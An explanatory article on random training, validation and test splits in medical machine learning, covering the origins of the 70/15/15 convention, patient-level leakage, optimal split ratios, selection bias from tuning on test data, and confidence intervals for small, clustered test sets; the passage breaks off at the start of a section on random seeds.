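# Random Training, Validation and Test Splits in Medical Machine Learning: The 70/15/15 Convention and Patient-Level Leakage

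## What are training, validation and test sets, and why are they drawn at random?

Training, validation and test sets are separate portions of one collection of data. Developers fit a model to the training set, use the validation set to adjust the model's settings and choose between versions of it, and keep the test set aside until the end to estimate how well the finished model will work on new cases. Medical studies usually assign records to the three sets at random, often in the proportions 70/15/15. A record is one row of data given to the model, such as an X-ray, one slice of a scan, one heartbeat or one hospital visit. A single patient may supply many records, which causes much of the trouble with random splitting in medicine.

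The three-way split is older than deep learning. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, trace today's definitions to the statistician Brian Ripley, who set them out in 1996. Ripley reserved the test set for assessing "a fully-specified classifier", meaning one with no choices left to make.

### One classifier, from fitting to final test

Suppose a hospital team wants a program to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The team has 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 patients, and a doctor's diagnosis for each photograph. A 70/15/15 split gives 700 photographs for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing.

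The first step is to fit the program, a neural network, to the training photographs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training photograph, the network produces a score between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares that score with the doctor's diagnosis and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all 700 photographs is called an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs.

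The team has to choose the hyperparameters, which are the settings that fitting does not determine. These include the number of layers in the network, how far the weights shift at each step and how heavily to penalise extreme weights. The team trains several versions with different hyperparameters, scores each on the 150 validation photographs and keeps the best.

The number of epochs is also a setting, and developers often choose it by early stopping. After each epoch, the team computes the error on the validation set. The training error tends to keep falling, but the validation error typically falls, flattens and then begins to rise, because the weights have started to fit chance features of the 700 training photographs. The validation error also fluctuates between epochs, so most developers wait through several epochs without improvement before they stop training. The team then goes back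 to the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error.

The team uses the test set only after fixing everything, including the cut-off score above which the program reports disease. It then runs the network once on the 150 test photographs. Suppose 30 of them show the disease and 120 do not, and the program flags 24 of the 30 and wrongly flags 12 of the 120.

- Accuracy is the share of all records that the program gets right: here 132 of 150, or 88%.
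- Sensitivity is the share of diseased records that it flags: 24 of 30, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy records that it correctly leaves alone: 108 of 120, or 90%.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random diseased record gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It does not depend on the cut-off.

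Accuracy alone can mislead badly. A program that called every one of these photographs healthy would score 80% and find nobody.

If the team changes the network because the result is disappointing, the 150 photographs are no longer a test set. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, data become a validation set once an estimate based on them affects which model the developers choose, whatever the data are called.

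### Why the training and validation scores are too high

A model can get a perfect score on its training data by memorizing the answers, so that score alone is not evidence that it has learned anything useful. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the true labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of images in ten categories, with random ones, so that nothing in a picture could predict its label. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it got 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but it got 85.75% on the test images.

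The bias in a validation score is subtler, because training never fits the weights directly to the validation records. It arises when the developer uses those records to choose between models. Suppose two models are equally good, and each one's validation error is independently as likely to fall below its true error as above it. The lower of the two errors will be too low 75% of the time, because it is too high only when both are. The developer picks the model with the lower error, so its validation score will usually make it look better than it is. Comparing more models increases this bias.

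*Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching handout, gives a worked example. A developer has 900 items for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68% on the test items and the developer's own method gets 64%. The developer changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps trying, and after eight experiments reaches 77%. Yet both methods may reliably classify 40% of cases and guess on the other 60%, giving each a true accuracy of 70%, with every change of setting just flipping some of the guesses. If exactly 40 of the 100 test items are reliably classified and each try guesses afresh on the other 60, a single try gets 77% or better about one time in twenty, and the best of eight tries does so about one time in three.

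Real data behave in the same way. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two forms of one classifier on thirteen benchmark datasets. One form had a single setting for how finely it distinguishes between cases, and the other had a separate setting for each input feature. On the "heart" benchmark, with 170 training cases and 13 features, the more flexible form had the better selection score after tuning (an error measure of 37.0 against 42.6) but a higher error on the test cases (22.8% against 16.7%). Cawley and Talbot expect this effect to be most severe when the sample is small and there are many settings to tune, as in much medical research.

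Keeping three sets apart leaves less data for training, which is a particular problem in small studies. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. The developer divides the data at random into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the fold left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. The result is the average of the k scores. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, recommends five or ten folds as a general rule. It still advises developers to hold out a test set, because if they use the folds to choose settings, the average is a validation score and comes out too high. The alternative to a separate test set is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole tuning procedure inside each round.

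### Two meanings of "validation"

In clinical statistics, "validation" has long meant checking a finished model without altering it, which machine-learning researchers call testing. Both meanings appear in medical journals. Walston and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 JAMA paper by Gulshan and colleagues on detecting diabetic retinopathy. Its "tuning set" is a validation set in the machine-learning sense, and its "validation set" is a test set. A group that later reproduced the work used the machine-learning terms and had to point out the change.

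Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage the word "validation" and prefer "tuning" for the middle step and "internal testing" or "external testing" for the last. The European Union's AI Act uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune it, and testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. "External validation" is still a common name for a test on patients from another hospital, period or data source. In a medical paper, "validation accuracy" is a tuning score if the researchers could still change the model after seeing it.

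### What random assignment buys

Random assignment keeps anyone's judgement from biasing the split, and it takes only a line of code. If the team instead trained on the oldest 700 photographs, the test photographs could differ from the training ones because cameras and referral habits change over the years. If a doctor picked 150 typical photographs for the test, the doctor would probably pass over the blurred and doubtful ones.

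Random assignment also gives the sets the same expected composition. Under a random 70/15/15 split, every record has the same 15% chance of landing in the test set, regardless of its content. If 30% of the records come from people over seventy, then on average 30% of the test records do too. The same holds for the make of the camera and for features that nobody recorded, which nobody could have balanced by hand.

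If 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease and each patient has one photograph, a random test set of 150 will contain three diseased patients on average, but about 4% of random draws will contain none, and sensitivity then cannot be calculated. The standard remedy is stratification, in which the developer splits the diseased and healthy records separately in the same proportions, so each set keeps roughly the class balance of the whole. scikit-learn's manual illustrates this with 50 records sorted by class, 45 common and 5 rare. Dividing them in list order into three parts, or folds, puts all five rare cases in one fold, while stratifying spreads them two, two and one. The manual also cautions, as few medical papers do, that stratification makes the folds more alike than chance would, so the spread of scores across folds understates the real uncertainty.

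The deepest reason for random assignment is statistical. Write $f$ for the finished classifier and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ test records, where $x_i$ is the photograph and $y_i$ the diagnosis. The test error is the fraction that $f$ gets wrong:

$$\hat\epsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

Each term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A hospital needs to know $\epsilon(f)$, the probability that $f$ is wrong about a new case from the same population. If each test record is drawn from that population and $f$ does not depend on it, then each term equals $\epsilon(f)$ on average, and so does their mean. The test error is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\epsilon(f)$. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats the problem like estimating the average height of a population from a sample. The training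 error has the same formula, but the argument fails for it because training fits $f$ to make those terms small.

All this assumes that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every record comes from the same underlying source, with the same mix of diseases, people and equipment. "Independent" means that, once you know the source, one record tells you nothing more about another. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* calls this a strong assumption, but says that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water".

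scikit-learn's manual notes that the assumption rarely holds in practice, and its example of a failure is a medical one: several samples from each of several patients. Two photographs of one eye share the same pattern of blood vessels and usually the same diagnosis. Once you have seen one, you know a lot about the other. Shuffling does nothing about this. It changes which set a photograph lands in and leaves the resemblance between the photographs exactly as it was.

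### The same 1,000 photographs, split two ways

The hospital team can apply its 70/15/15 split to photographs or to patients. In a record-level split, it shuffles the 1,000 photographs and assigns each one to a set, regardless of which patient it came from. In a patient-level split, it shuffles the 100 patients and assigns all ten of each patient's photographs to the same set.

| | Record-level split | Patient-level split |
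|---|---|---|
| Photographs for training / validation / test | 700 / 150 / 150 | 700 / 150 / 150 |
| Patients with photographs in the training set | practically all 100 | 70 |
| Patients with photographs in the test set | about 80 | 15 |
| Test patients who also appear in the training set | practically all | none |

Both splits put the same number of photographs in each set, so readers cannot tell which split a team made from a paper that reports only those counts. Under the record-level split, a test photograph has, on average, more than six of the same patient's nine other photographs in the training set, and the chance that it has none there is about 2 in 100,000. The weights of $f$ then depend on other pictures of the same eyes that appear in the test set, so the argument that the test gives an unbiased estimate no longer holds for new patients. This is called patient-level leakage, and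 it can let a network score well partly by matching the patient instead of finding the disease.

The patient-level split restores the missing independence, because none of the 15 test patients influenced $f$. The 150 photographs are still not 150 independent observations, since ten pictures of one person resemble each other. The score is therefore right on average, but it varies more from one random draw to the next than a score from 150 separate people would.

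## Where does 70/15/15 come from, and is there a best ratio?

The most traceable source of 70/15/15 is a software default. MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical computing, has neural network training tools that divide the user's data automatically. The default is a random division in the ratios 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, according to *Divide Data for Optimal Neural Network Training*, a manual page from MATLAB's maker, MathWorks. A researcher who keeps the default therefore gets a 70/15/15 split, made at random and record by record. MathWorks gives no reason for the numbers.

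The 70/15/15 ratio probably spread through MATLAB's default but did not originate there. On the MATLAB user forum, Hoda (2011), in *setting input data division ratio*, described the default as 60/20/20 and asked how to change it to 70/15/15. An earlier version may have had a different default, or Hoda may have misread it, but either way Hoda already wanted 70/15/15 for some other reason. When khalifa (2015), in *dividing the data in neural network*, asked the same forum how to divide data from an oil reservoir, another user, Greg Heath, replied that the default was 0.7/0.15/0.15 and that this was "usually good enough". *Practical Training Issues*, undated lecture slides on a University of Texas at Arlington server, gives the same percentages in brackets, also without justification. The slides refer to training algorithms by their MATLAB function names, so the slides and the software probably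 share a source.

Researchers who use 70/15/15 today rarely explain why they chose it over other ratios. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, an Alzheimer's study from October 2026, split 6,400 brain images this way on the grounds that 70% is enough to fit the model, one 15% share supports model selection and the other gives an estimate on untouched data. These reasons apply equally to 60/20/20. Only nine of the 960 test images came from people with moderate dementia, so a test set that looks large overall can still contain very few images from the patients who matter most. Outside medicine, *Improving airport security with IoT-powered deep learning methods for threat detection* calls 70:15:15 "a commonly accepted practice", which accurately describes why people use it.

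Nobody seems to have derived 70/15/15 from anything. Dubbs (2021) writes that people typically choose training and test set sizes "by gut and tradition".

The other common ratios are no better justified. *Sample observed effects* lists two common explanations for 80/20: a formula, discussed below, and the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes. The Pareto principle has no bearing on how many patients a model needs to learn from. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, gives 80:20 and 64:16:20 as the conventional splits and adds that no consensus exists. The 64:16:20 split is 80/20 applied twice, with 20% of the data going to the test set and then 20% of the remainder going to the validation set.

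Developers use ratios as extreme as 98/1/1 for very large collections, since one percent of a million records is still 10,000. The hospital team has 1,000 photographs, so the same split would leave ten for validation and ten for testing.

### What the ratio trades off

Each patient can help either train or test the model. More training patients make a better model, though each extra patient usually helps less than the one before. More test patients make the score more precise, and doubling the test set cuts the random error in the score by about 29%. A larger validation set leaves fewer patients for training and testing.

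The split ratio can change which model scores higher. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) describes a researcher who finds that model A beats model B in 5-fold cross-validation, while B beats A in 10-fold. Five folds leave 80% of the data for training and ten folds leave 90%. The researcher cannot tell from these two results whether B is more complex and needs the extra data, or whether it scored higher by chance on the test records.

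A split ratio can only be best for a particular purpose. Statisticians have worked out several answers, which differ mainly because the statisticians had different purposes in mind.

### The square-root rule

*Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022) gives a neat answer for linear regression, which predicts an outcome (say, blood pressure) as a weighted sum of features. If a share $g$ of $N$ records goes into the test set, $n = (1-g)N$ records are for training and $m = gN$ are for testing. The model has $p$ weights to estimate, counting the constant term. The noise, which is the part of the outcome that no model could predict from those features, has variance $\sigma^2$. The test error $\hat E$ is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome over the $m$ test records.

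Two facts about $\hat E$ matter. Its average is about

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right),$$

because even a perfect model would have an error of $\sigma^2$, and each weight that the developer has to estimate from $n$ records adds another $\sigma^2/n$. Its variance is about $2\sigma^4/m$ when the noise follows a bell curve, so the score becomes steadier as the test set grows.

Joseph chose to minimise the average of $\hat E^2$, which equals the square of the average plus the variance. This penalises both a poor model and an unsteady score. After dropping terms that shrink as fast as $1/N^2$, the result is

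$$\sigma^4\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{2p}{1-g} + \frac{2}{g}\right]\right).$$

Only the square bracket depends on the split. Its first term grows as the training set shrinks, and its second grows as the test set shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{2p}{(1-g)^2} = \frac{2}{g^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1-g}{g} = \sqrt{p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}+1}.$$

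The ratio of training to test data should therefore be $\sqrt p : 1$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. The best split is 50/50 with one parameter and 90/10 with 81.

For three sets, Joseph applied the same share twice. The test set takes $g$ of the data, the validation set takes $g$ of what remains, and the training set keeps $(1-g)^2$. That works out as $p : \sqrt p : (\sqrt p + 1)$. With $p = 16$ the ratio is 16 : 4 : 5, or 64/16/20, which is exactly the split that Achterweust and colleagues call conventional. The other familiar ratios also correspond to some value of $p$, at least roughly:

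| Conventional split | Nearest number of parameters | Split under Joseph's rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60/20/20 | 12 | 60.2 / 17.4 / 22.4 |
| 64/16/20 | 16 | 64.0 / 16.0 / 20.0 |
| 70/15/15 | 32 | 72.2 / 12.8 / 15.0 |
| 98/1/1 | 9,801 | 98.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

The 70/15/15 split matches this rule only loosely, and no value of $p$ would make the match exact, because the rule always makes the validation set smaller than the test set. There is also no sign that anyone chose 70/15/15 with a 32-parameter regression in mind.

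*Sample observed effects* gives a scaling law from work on neural networks that predates Joseph's paper. Under this law, the validation share should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters. For large $p$, this is nearly the same as Joseph's rule.

Joseph's simulations support the derivation within its own assumptions. In one, the data came from polynomial curves with 4 or 9 parameters, with 100 records per parameter. Over 10,000 random runs, the best test share was close to the predicted one third for 4 parameters and one quarter for 9. In another, the model only estimated an average, and the predicted 50/50 split held up even with ten records.

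However, the derivation assumes that a linear regression describes the data well, the noise is the same everywhere, $N$ is large, and the records are independent. Ten photographs of one patient are not independent, so a team using the rule would have to count patients rather than photographs. Most medical classifiers also predict a yes or no, for which squared-error regression is at best a rough approximation.

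To estimate $p$, Joseph suggests first fitting a large regression to the full dataset and letting a standard selection criterion decide how many terms to keep. On a concrete-strength dataset, this gave $p = 41$ and a test share of 13.5%. Joseph rounded the share down to 10% because the true relationship probably had more terms than the regression could include. All four prediction methods that Joseph compared had larger errors with a 50/50 split than with the 90/10 split, and two of them swapped places in the ranking.

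Counting parameters this way does not work for deep networks. The network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels had about 1.6 million weights, for which the formula gives a test share of one record in 1,266. That is less than one of the hospital team's 1,000 photographs. Joseph replies that developers constrain such networks heavily during training, so the effective number of parameters could be small. That is plausible, but Joseph leaves the counting of effective parameters to future research. Until that is done, a medical imaging team cannot use the rule to choose a split.

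Oddly, $N$ also cancels out, so under the rule a study with 500 patients and one with 500,000 should use the same ratio if the right model has the same number of parameters, $p$. The usual argument for 98/1/1, though, is that big datasets need only a small test share. Both can hold if developers with more data fit bigger models, since $p$ then grows with $N$.

### Other purposes, other ratios

Dubbs also studied linear regression but reached a very different answer. Dubbs wanted the test error to be as close as possible to $\sigma^2$, the true noise, so that the score reflects how predictable the outcome is. For this purpose, the training set should grow only as the two-thirds power of the dataset's size. With ten features and a million records, Dubbs's formula puts about 48,000 records, or 5%, in the training set, while Joseph's rule puts 76% there.

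Both results are correct, but they use different criteria. In Joseph's criterion, the penalty for a small training set is proportional to $p/n$, while in Dubbs's it is roughly proportional to $(p/n)^2$, which becomes negligible much sooner. Once the training set has 48,000 records, adding more hardly changes how close the score comes to $\sigma^2$, so the rest are more useful for testing. Few hospitals, though, would accept a model trained on 5% of their patients. *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression* (Dubbs, 2025) later found practically the same split for ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalises large weights.

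In *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators*, Afendras and Markatou (2015) considered only the variance of a score averaged over many random splits. When there are many more records than features, they found that training on half the data minimizes this variance for a broad class of error measures, including those for linear and logistic regression, whatever the distribution of the data. A hospital that also wants a good model has no reason to limit training to half the data.

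The best ratio also depends on what happens to the model after testing. Many developers refit the model on all the data before putting it to use. They use the split only to estimate accuracy, so what matters is how well the score of a model trained on part of the data estimates the accuracy of the final one.

### Gene-expression data and the two-thirds rule

Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, took up exactly this question. Their subject was gene-expression data, in which a laboratory measures the activity of thousands of genes in perhaps a hundred tissue samples. They assumed that the developer refits the classifier on all $n$ samples at the end. They then split the squared error of the accuracy estimate, for a training set of $t$ samples, into three terms:

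- $A$ is the variation in true accuracy between classifiers that developers would get from different training sets of size $t$.
- $V$ is the random error from testing on only $n - t$ samples.
- $B$ is the square of the bias, which arises because a classifier that learned from $t$ samples is usually worse than one that learned from all $n$.

In their simulations, $A$ was usually small. $B$ dominated when the training set was small, and $V$ often dominated when the test set was very small. The best split minimizes the sum of the three terms.

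The simulated datasets had 50, 100 or 200 samples in two equally common classes. Between 1 and 50 genes differed between the classes, by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. With 200 samples, the best training set size ranged from 10 to 170. When 50 genes each differed by half a standard deviation, 170 training samples were best, since combining many weak signals takes a lot of data. When only one gene differed by that much, 10 were best, because the classifier could reach only 52% accuracy and more training data would have helped little. When 50 genes differed by two standard deviations, any training set from 20 to 190 samples did about equally well.

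The best training share also depended on the size of the dataset. With ten genes differing by one standard deviation, it was 65% for 200 samples and 80% for 100 or 50. A classifier needs a minimum number of training cases, which is a larger fraction of a small dataset. Dobbin and Simon doubted that anyone should split 50 samples at all, and preferred resampling methods such as cross-validation at that size.

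They also applied a version of the method to five real datasets. For each training size, they drew 1,000 random splits, estimated the three terms and found the minimum. The last two columns below give the extra error in the accuracy estimate from using a rule of thumb instead of the best split, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| What the classifier told apart | Samples | Best training share | Accuracy with all data | Extra error, 2/3 for training | Extra error, 1/2 for training |
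|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subtype of lymphoma from others | 240 | 63% | 96% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Kidney cancer from normal kidney | 152 | 53% | 98% | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Two acute leukaemias | 72 | 56% | 95% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Two brain tumours | 131 | 31% | 83% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Grade 3 tumours from lower grades | 117 | 26% | 78% | 0.004 | 0.001 |

For the brain tumour data, accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training samples, because the samples fell into two clear groups that only partly matched the diagnoses. Adding more training samples only made the test set smaller. Even so, the two-thirds rule was 2.2 percentage points worse than the best split there, and less than half a point worse on every other dataset.

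Dobbin and Simon concluded that using two-thirds of the data for training is close to optimal when there are at least 100 samples and a classifier trained on all of them would be at least 85% accurate. Their evidence covers linear classifiers, up to about 240 samples, and class ratios no greater than two to one. They warn that very different classifiers may learn at a different rate. A deep network trained to detect a rare disease from 50,000 X-rays falls outside all of these limits, so their result supports 70/15/15 only indirectly.

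### How much a poor ratio costs

The small numbers in those last two columns are typical. *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, a theoretical paper by Kearns from the 1990s, examines what share of the data to hold back for choosing how complex a model should be. Kearns calls the held-back part test data, but this field calls it a validation set, so the result bears on the middle number in 70/15/15.

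In the deliberately simple test problem, a line from 0 to 1 is divided into $s$ equal segments with alternating labels, and the model has to find the boundaries from 5,000 random points, 30% of which have the wrong label. When $s$ was 10, holding back any share between 10% and 50% gave nearly the same final error. When $s$ was 100, holding back half was clearly worse. Holding back about 10% was nearly optimal for every $s$ that Kearns tried, up to 500. His theoretical calculations showed a similar pattern. For 10,000 points, the calculated optimum fell from 52% to 19% as $s$ rose from 10 to 1,000, but for small $s$ the error changed so little over a wide range around the optimum that the exact share hardly mattered. Kearns warned against reading anything into the precise percentages.

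The quantity that Joseph's formula minimises also rises slowly as the test share moves away from its best value. With $p = 32$ and 1,000 records, the best test share is 15%. A 30% share increases the quantity by about 0.9%, and a 50% share increases it by about 4%. A team therefore gains little by deliberating between 70/15/15 and 80/10/10, provided that both leave enough patients in the test set.

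McAlinn and Takanashi judged each test-set size by the sum of the model's expected error and the variance of that error, and showed that the best size depends on how noisy the data are. The noise level can't be estimated from the data without strong assumptions, so they instead calculated how noisy the data would have to be for a given conventional split to be best. In one of their datasets, the task is to predict disease progression in 442 people with diabetes. For a linear model, 80/20 is best if the noise variance is about 0.41 on their scale, and 90/10 is best if it is about 0.09. For a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, the corresponding variances are 2.19 and 0.16. Using 80/20 for both models therefore amounts to assuming that the noise variance in the same data is about five times higher for the random forest than for the linear model.

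On McAlinn and Takanashi's other four datasets, 80/20 was not the best split for a random forest at any noise level, because the forest needed more training data. Most of the best splits they found corresponded to between 4 and 20 folds, so the conventional ratios are in the right range. But they conclude that no split is best for every problem, and they advise trying several sizes. Their formulas are tightest for numerical outcomes with symmetric noise, and give only a looser upper bound on the variance for yes-or-no diagnoses.

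A similar result holds for split conformal prediction, a method that uses held-back data to put a margin of error around each prediction. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that equal halves are not generally optimal for this method and that the best ratio depends on the learning algorithm, although practitioners have mostly treated the split as fixed.

### Choosing the ratio by the test score

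Trying several split sizes is good advice only if the developer doesn't use the test score to compare them. Some medical researchers do, and then report that score.

Ganie, Pramanik and Zhao (2026), in *A hybrid ViT-L/32–MaxViT-L architecture with adaptive gated fusion*, trained a network with 519 million weights to sort 4,000 images from inside the digestive tract into eight categories. They kept the validation share at 10% and tried seven training shares. Accuracy on the test images was 93.84% with 50% of the images for training, 95.12% with 60% and 96.38% with 70%. It then slipped to 96.12% with 75% and 95.91% with 80%. They selected 70:10:20 for all later experiments, and 96.38% is the accuracy that they report as the model's overall result and use in their comparison with other models. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the split as 60/10/30, so it is not entirely clear which images the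 final figure refers to.)

By the definition in the Georgia Tech notes, those test images had become validation data, so the winning score is biased upwards. If all seven ratios were equally good, and each score came from a fresh set of 804 test images, the best of the seven scores would, by luck, average about 0.9 percentage points above the true accuracy. The winning ratio beat the runner-up by 0.26 points, or about two images in 804.

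More fundamentally, the test score is the wrong measure for choosing a ratio. More training data make a model better on average, or at least no worse. Choosing the ratio with the highest expected score therefore always favors the largest training set and the smallest test set, which defeats the purpose of having a test set. When a middle ratio scores highest, the most likely reason is chance. Ganie and colleagues suggest that scores fell when more than 70% of the data went to training because smaller test sets give less stable estimates. But instability raises a score as often as it lowers it, so it casts doubt on the whole ranking, including the top ratio.

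The inflation from this one choice is probably modest. Most of the increase from 93.84% to 96.38% looks like real learning, since the training set grew from 2,000 images to 2,800. However, 96.38% is also the best result in the paper's comparisons of fusion methods, embedding sizes and fine-tuning schedules. If the researchers made those choices using the same test images, each one added a little more upward bias to the final figure.

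Other studies have also chosen their split ratio by comparing results. *Large Separable Kernel Attention–Driven Multidimensional Feature Cross-Level Fusion Classification Network*, a study of cartilage injury in knee scans, tried training-to-test ratios from 6:4 to 9:1 and found 8:2 best, with 99.7% accuracy on the test set. *Data-Driven Prediction of Maternal Nutritional Status in Ethiopia* (2025) tried 70/30, 75/25 and 80/20 and chose 80/20 "for optimal performance". Even MathWorks invites this practice on the manual page behind the 70/15/15 default, where it describes the test error as something developers use to compare different models.

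Dobbin and Simon's procedure also tries many ratios on the same data, but it looks for the ratio whose score is the most accurate estimate, whether that score is high or low. A developer who wants to tune the ratio by performance can set the test patients aside first and vary only the division between training and validation. The simplest course is to fix the ratio before seeing any score, for a reason unrelated to the scores. *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, a July 2026 study of models that use numerical features from medical scans, split its data 50:50 instead of "the more common 70:30 or 80:20" because its datasets were small and the usual ratios would have left too few test patients for a stable result.

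## How far can one random split be trusted?

A test score from a random split is right on average, but a team usually makes only one split, and the score from that split can be far from the true value. The likely error depends mostly on how many patients are in the test set and, for sensitivity, on how many of them have the disease. The percentage of data held out for testing matters only because it helps determine those numbers.

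### Twelve out of fifteen

Suppose a study has 1,000 patients with one photograph each, and 100 of them have the disease. A stratified 70/15/15 split puts 150 patients in the test set, 15 of them diseased. The program finds 12 of the 15, so its sensitivity is 80%. Finding one more or one fewer would have changed that figure by almost seven percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much doubt this leaves. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value about 95% of the time. Edwin Wilson's 1927 method for proportions keeps every true sensitivity $p$ that could plausibly have produced the observed one, $\hat p$, in $n$ diseased patients. "Plausibly" means that the two lie within 1.96 standard errors of each other:

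$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 15$, the values of $p$ that pass run from 55% to 93%. The program might miss nearly half of all diseased patients, or only one in fourteen. (A common shortcut puts $\hat p$ in place of $p$ under the root. Here it gives 60% to just over 100%, which is impossible.)

The same test set gives a much more precise estimate of specificity, because it contains 135 healthy patients. If the program correctly clears 122 of them, the interval for specificity is 84% to 94%.

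With 10,000 patients and the same 15% share, the test set has 150 diseased patients, and a sensitivity of 80% comes with an interval of 73% to 86%. Ten times as many patients make the interval about three times narrower, since its width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 100,000 patients, even a 1% test set would contain 100 diseased patients and give an interval of 71% to 87%, far narrower than the interval from a 15% test set drawn from 1,000 patients.

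In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested many ways of computing confidence intervals on 24 imaging tasks. The number of test cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the performance measure and the method. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval.

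Academic papers seldom meet that standard. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in an image) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. More than half did not assess the variability of their results, and one paper gave confidence intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) also includes classification papers from the same meeting. Over half of the papers it covers gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 12% of the classification papers that did used confidence intervals.

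### Ten photographs are not ten patients

The calculation above suits a study with one photograph per patient, but the hospital team's patient-level test set has 150 photographs of only 15 people. If the program misreads one photograph of a person with a cloudy lens, it will probably misread that person's other photographs too.

Write $r$ for the correlation between the program's results on two photographs of the same patient. If $r = 0$, photographs of one patient are no more alike in this respect than photographs of strangers. If $r = 1$, the program gets all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong. With $k$ photographs per patient and $n$ in total, the variance of the average score is

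$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (k-1)r\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result. The bracket is there because each photograph shares some of its luck with $k-1$ others. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent photographs that would give an equally precise score:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, and they call the bracket the design effect. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* uses this term and defines $r$ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Here each patient is a cluster.

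If $r = 0.5$, the team's 150 photographs provide as much information as $150/5.5$, or about 27, independent ones. Treating the photographs as independent gives an interval of 82% to 92% around the program's 88% accuracy, while using 27 effective photographs gives 71% to 96%. If the 30 diseased photographs came from three patients, they are equivalent to between five and six independent ones, and the interval around the program's 80% sensitivity runs from about 39% to 96%.

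Taking more photographs of the same patients hardly helps. With 100 photographs of each of the 15 patients, 1,500 in all, the effective number would rise only from 27 to 30, and it can never exceed $15/r$. One photograph from each of 150 patients would give an effective number of 150.

Nobody knows $r$ in advance, and patients rarely supply equal numbers of records. A bootstrap over patients avoids both problems. The team draws 15 patients at random from the 15 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It computes the score on all of their photographs, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. (With only 15 patients even this is rough.)

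In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) computed intervals for a test set of 1,579 sequences of blood results from 390 patients, both by resampling sequences and by resampling patients. Resampling patients made the intervals wider by a median factor of 1.47, which corresponds to a design effect of about 2.2. With roughly four sequences per patient, that implies an $r$ of about 0.4, so 0.5 is plausible. Their model's largest gain over the base rate was for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders. That result is based on 21 positive sequences from four patients, and the interval for its AUC runs from 0.43, which is worse than guessing, to 0.99.

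Sometimes the correction is impossible because nobody kept a record of which patient each image came from. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer*, a November 2026 study, reports image-level Wilson intervals and acknowledges that several images may come from one patient. Those intervals are probably too narrow, and there is no way to tell by how much.

### Changing the random seed

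A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Changing it puts different patients in the training and test sets. If a score moves a lot when only the seed changes, much of the original score was luck.

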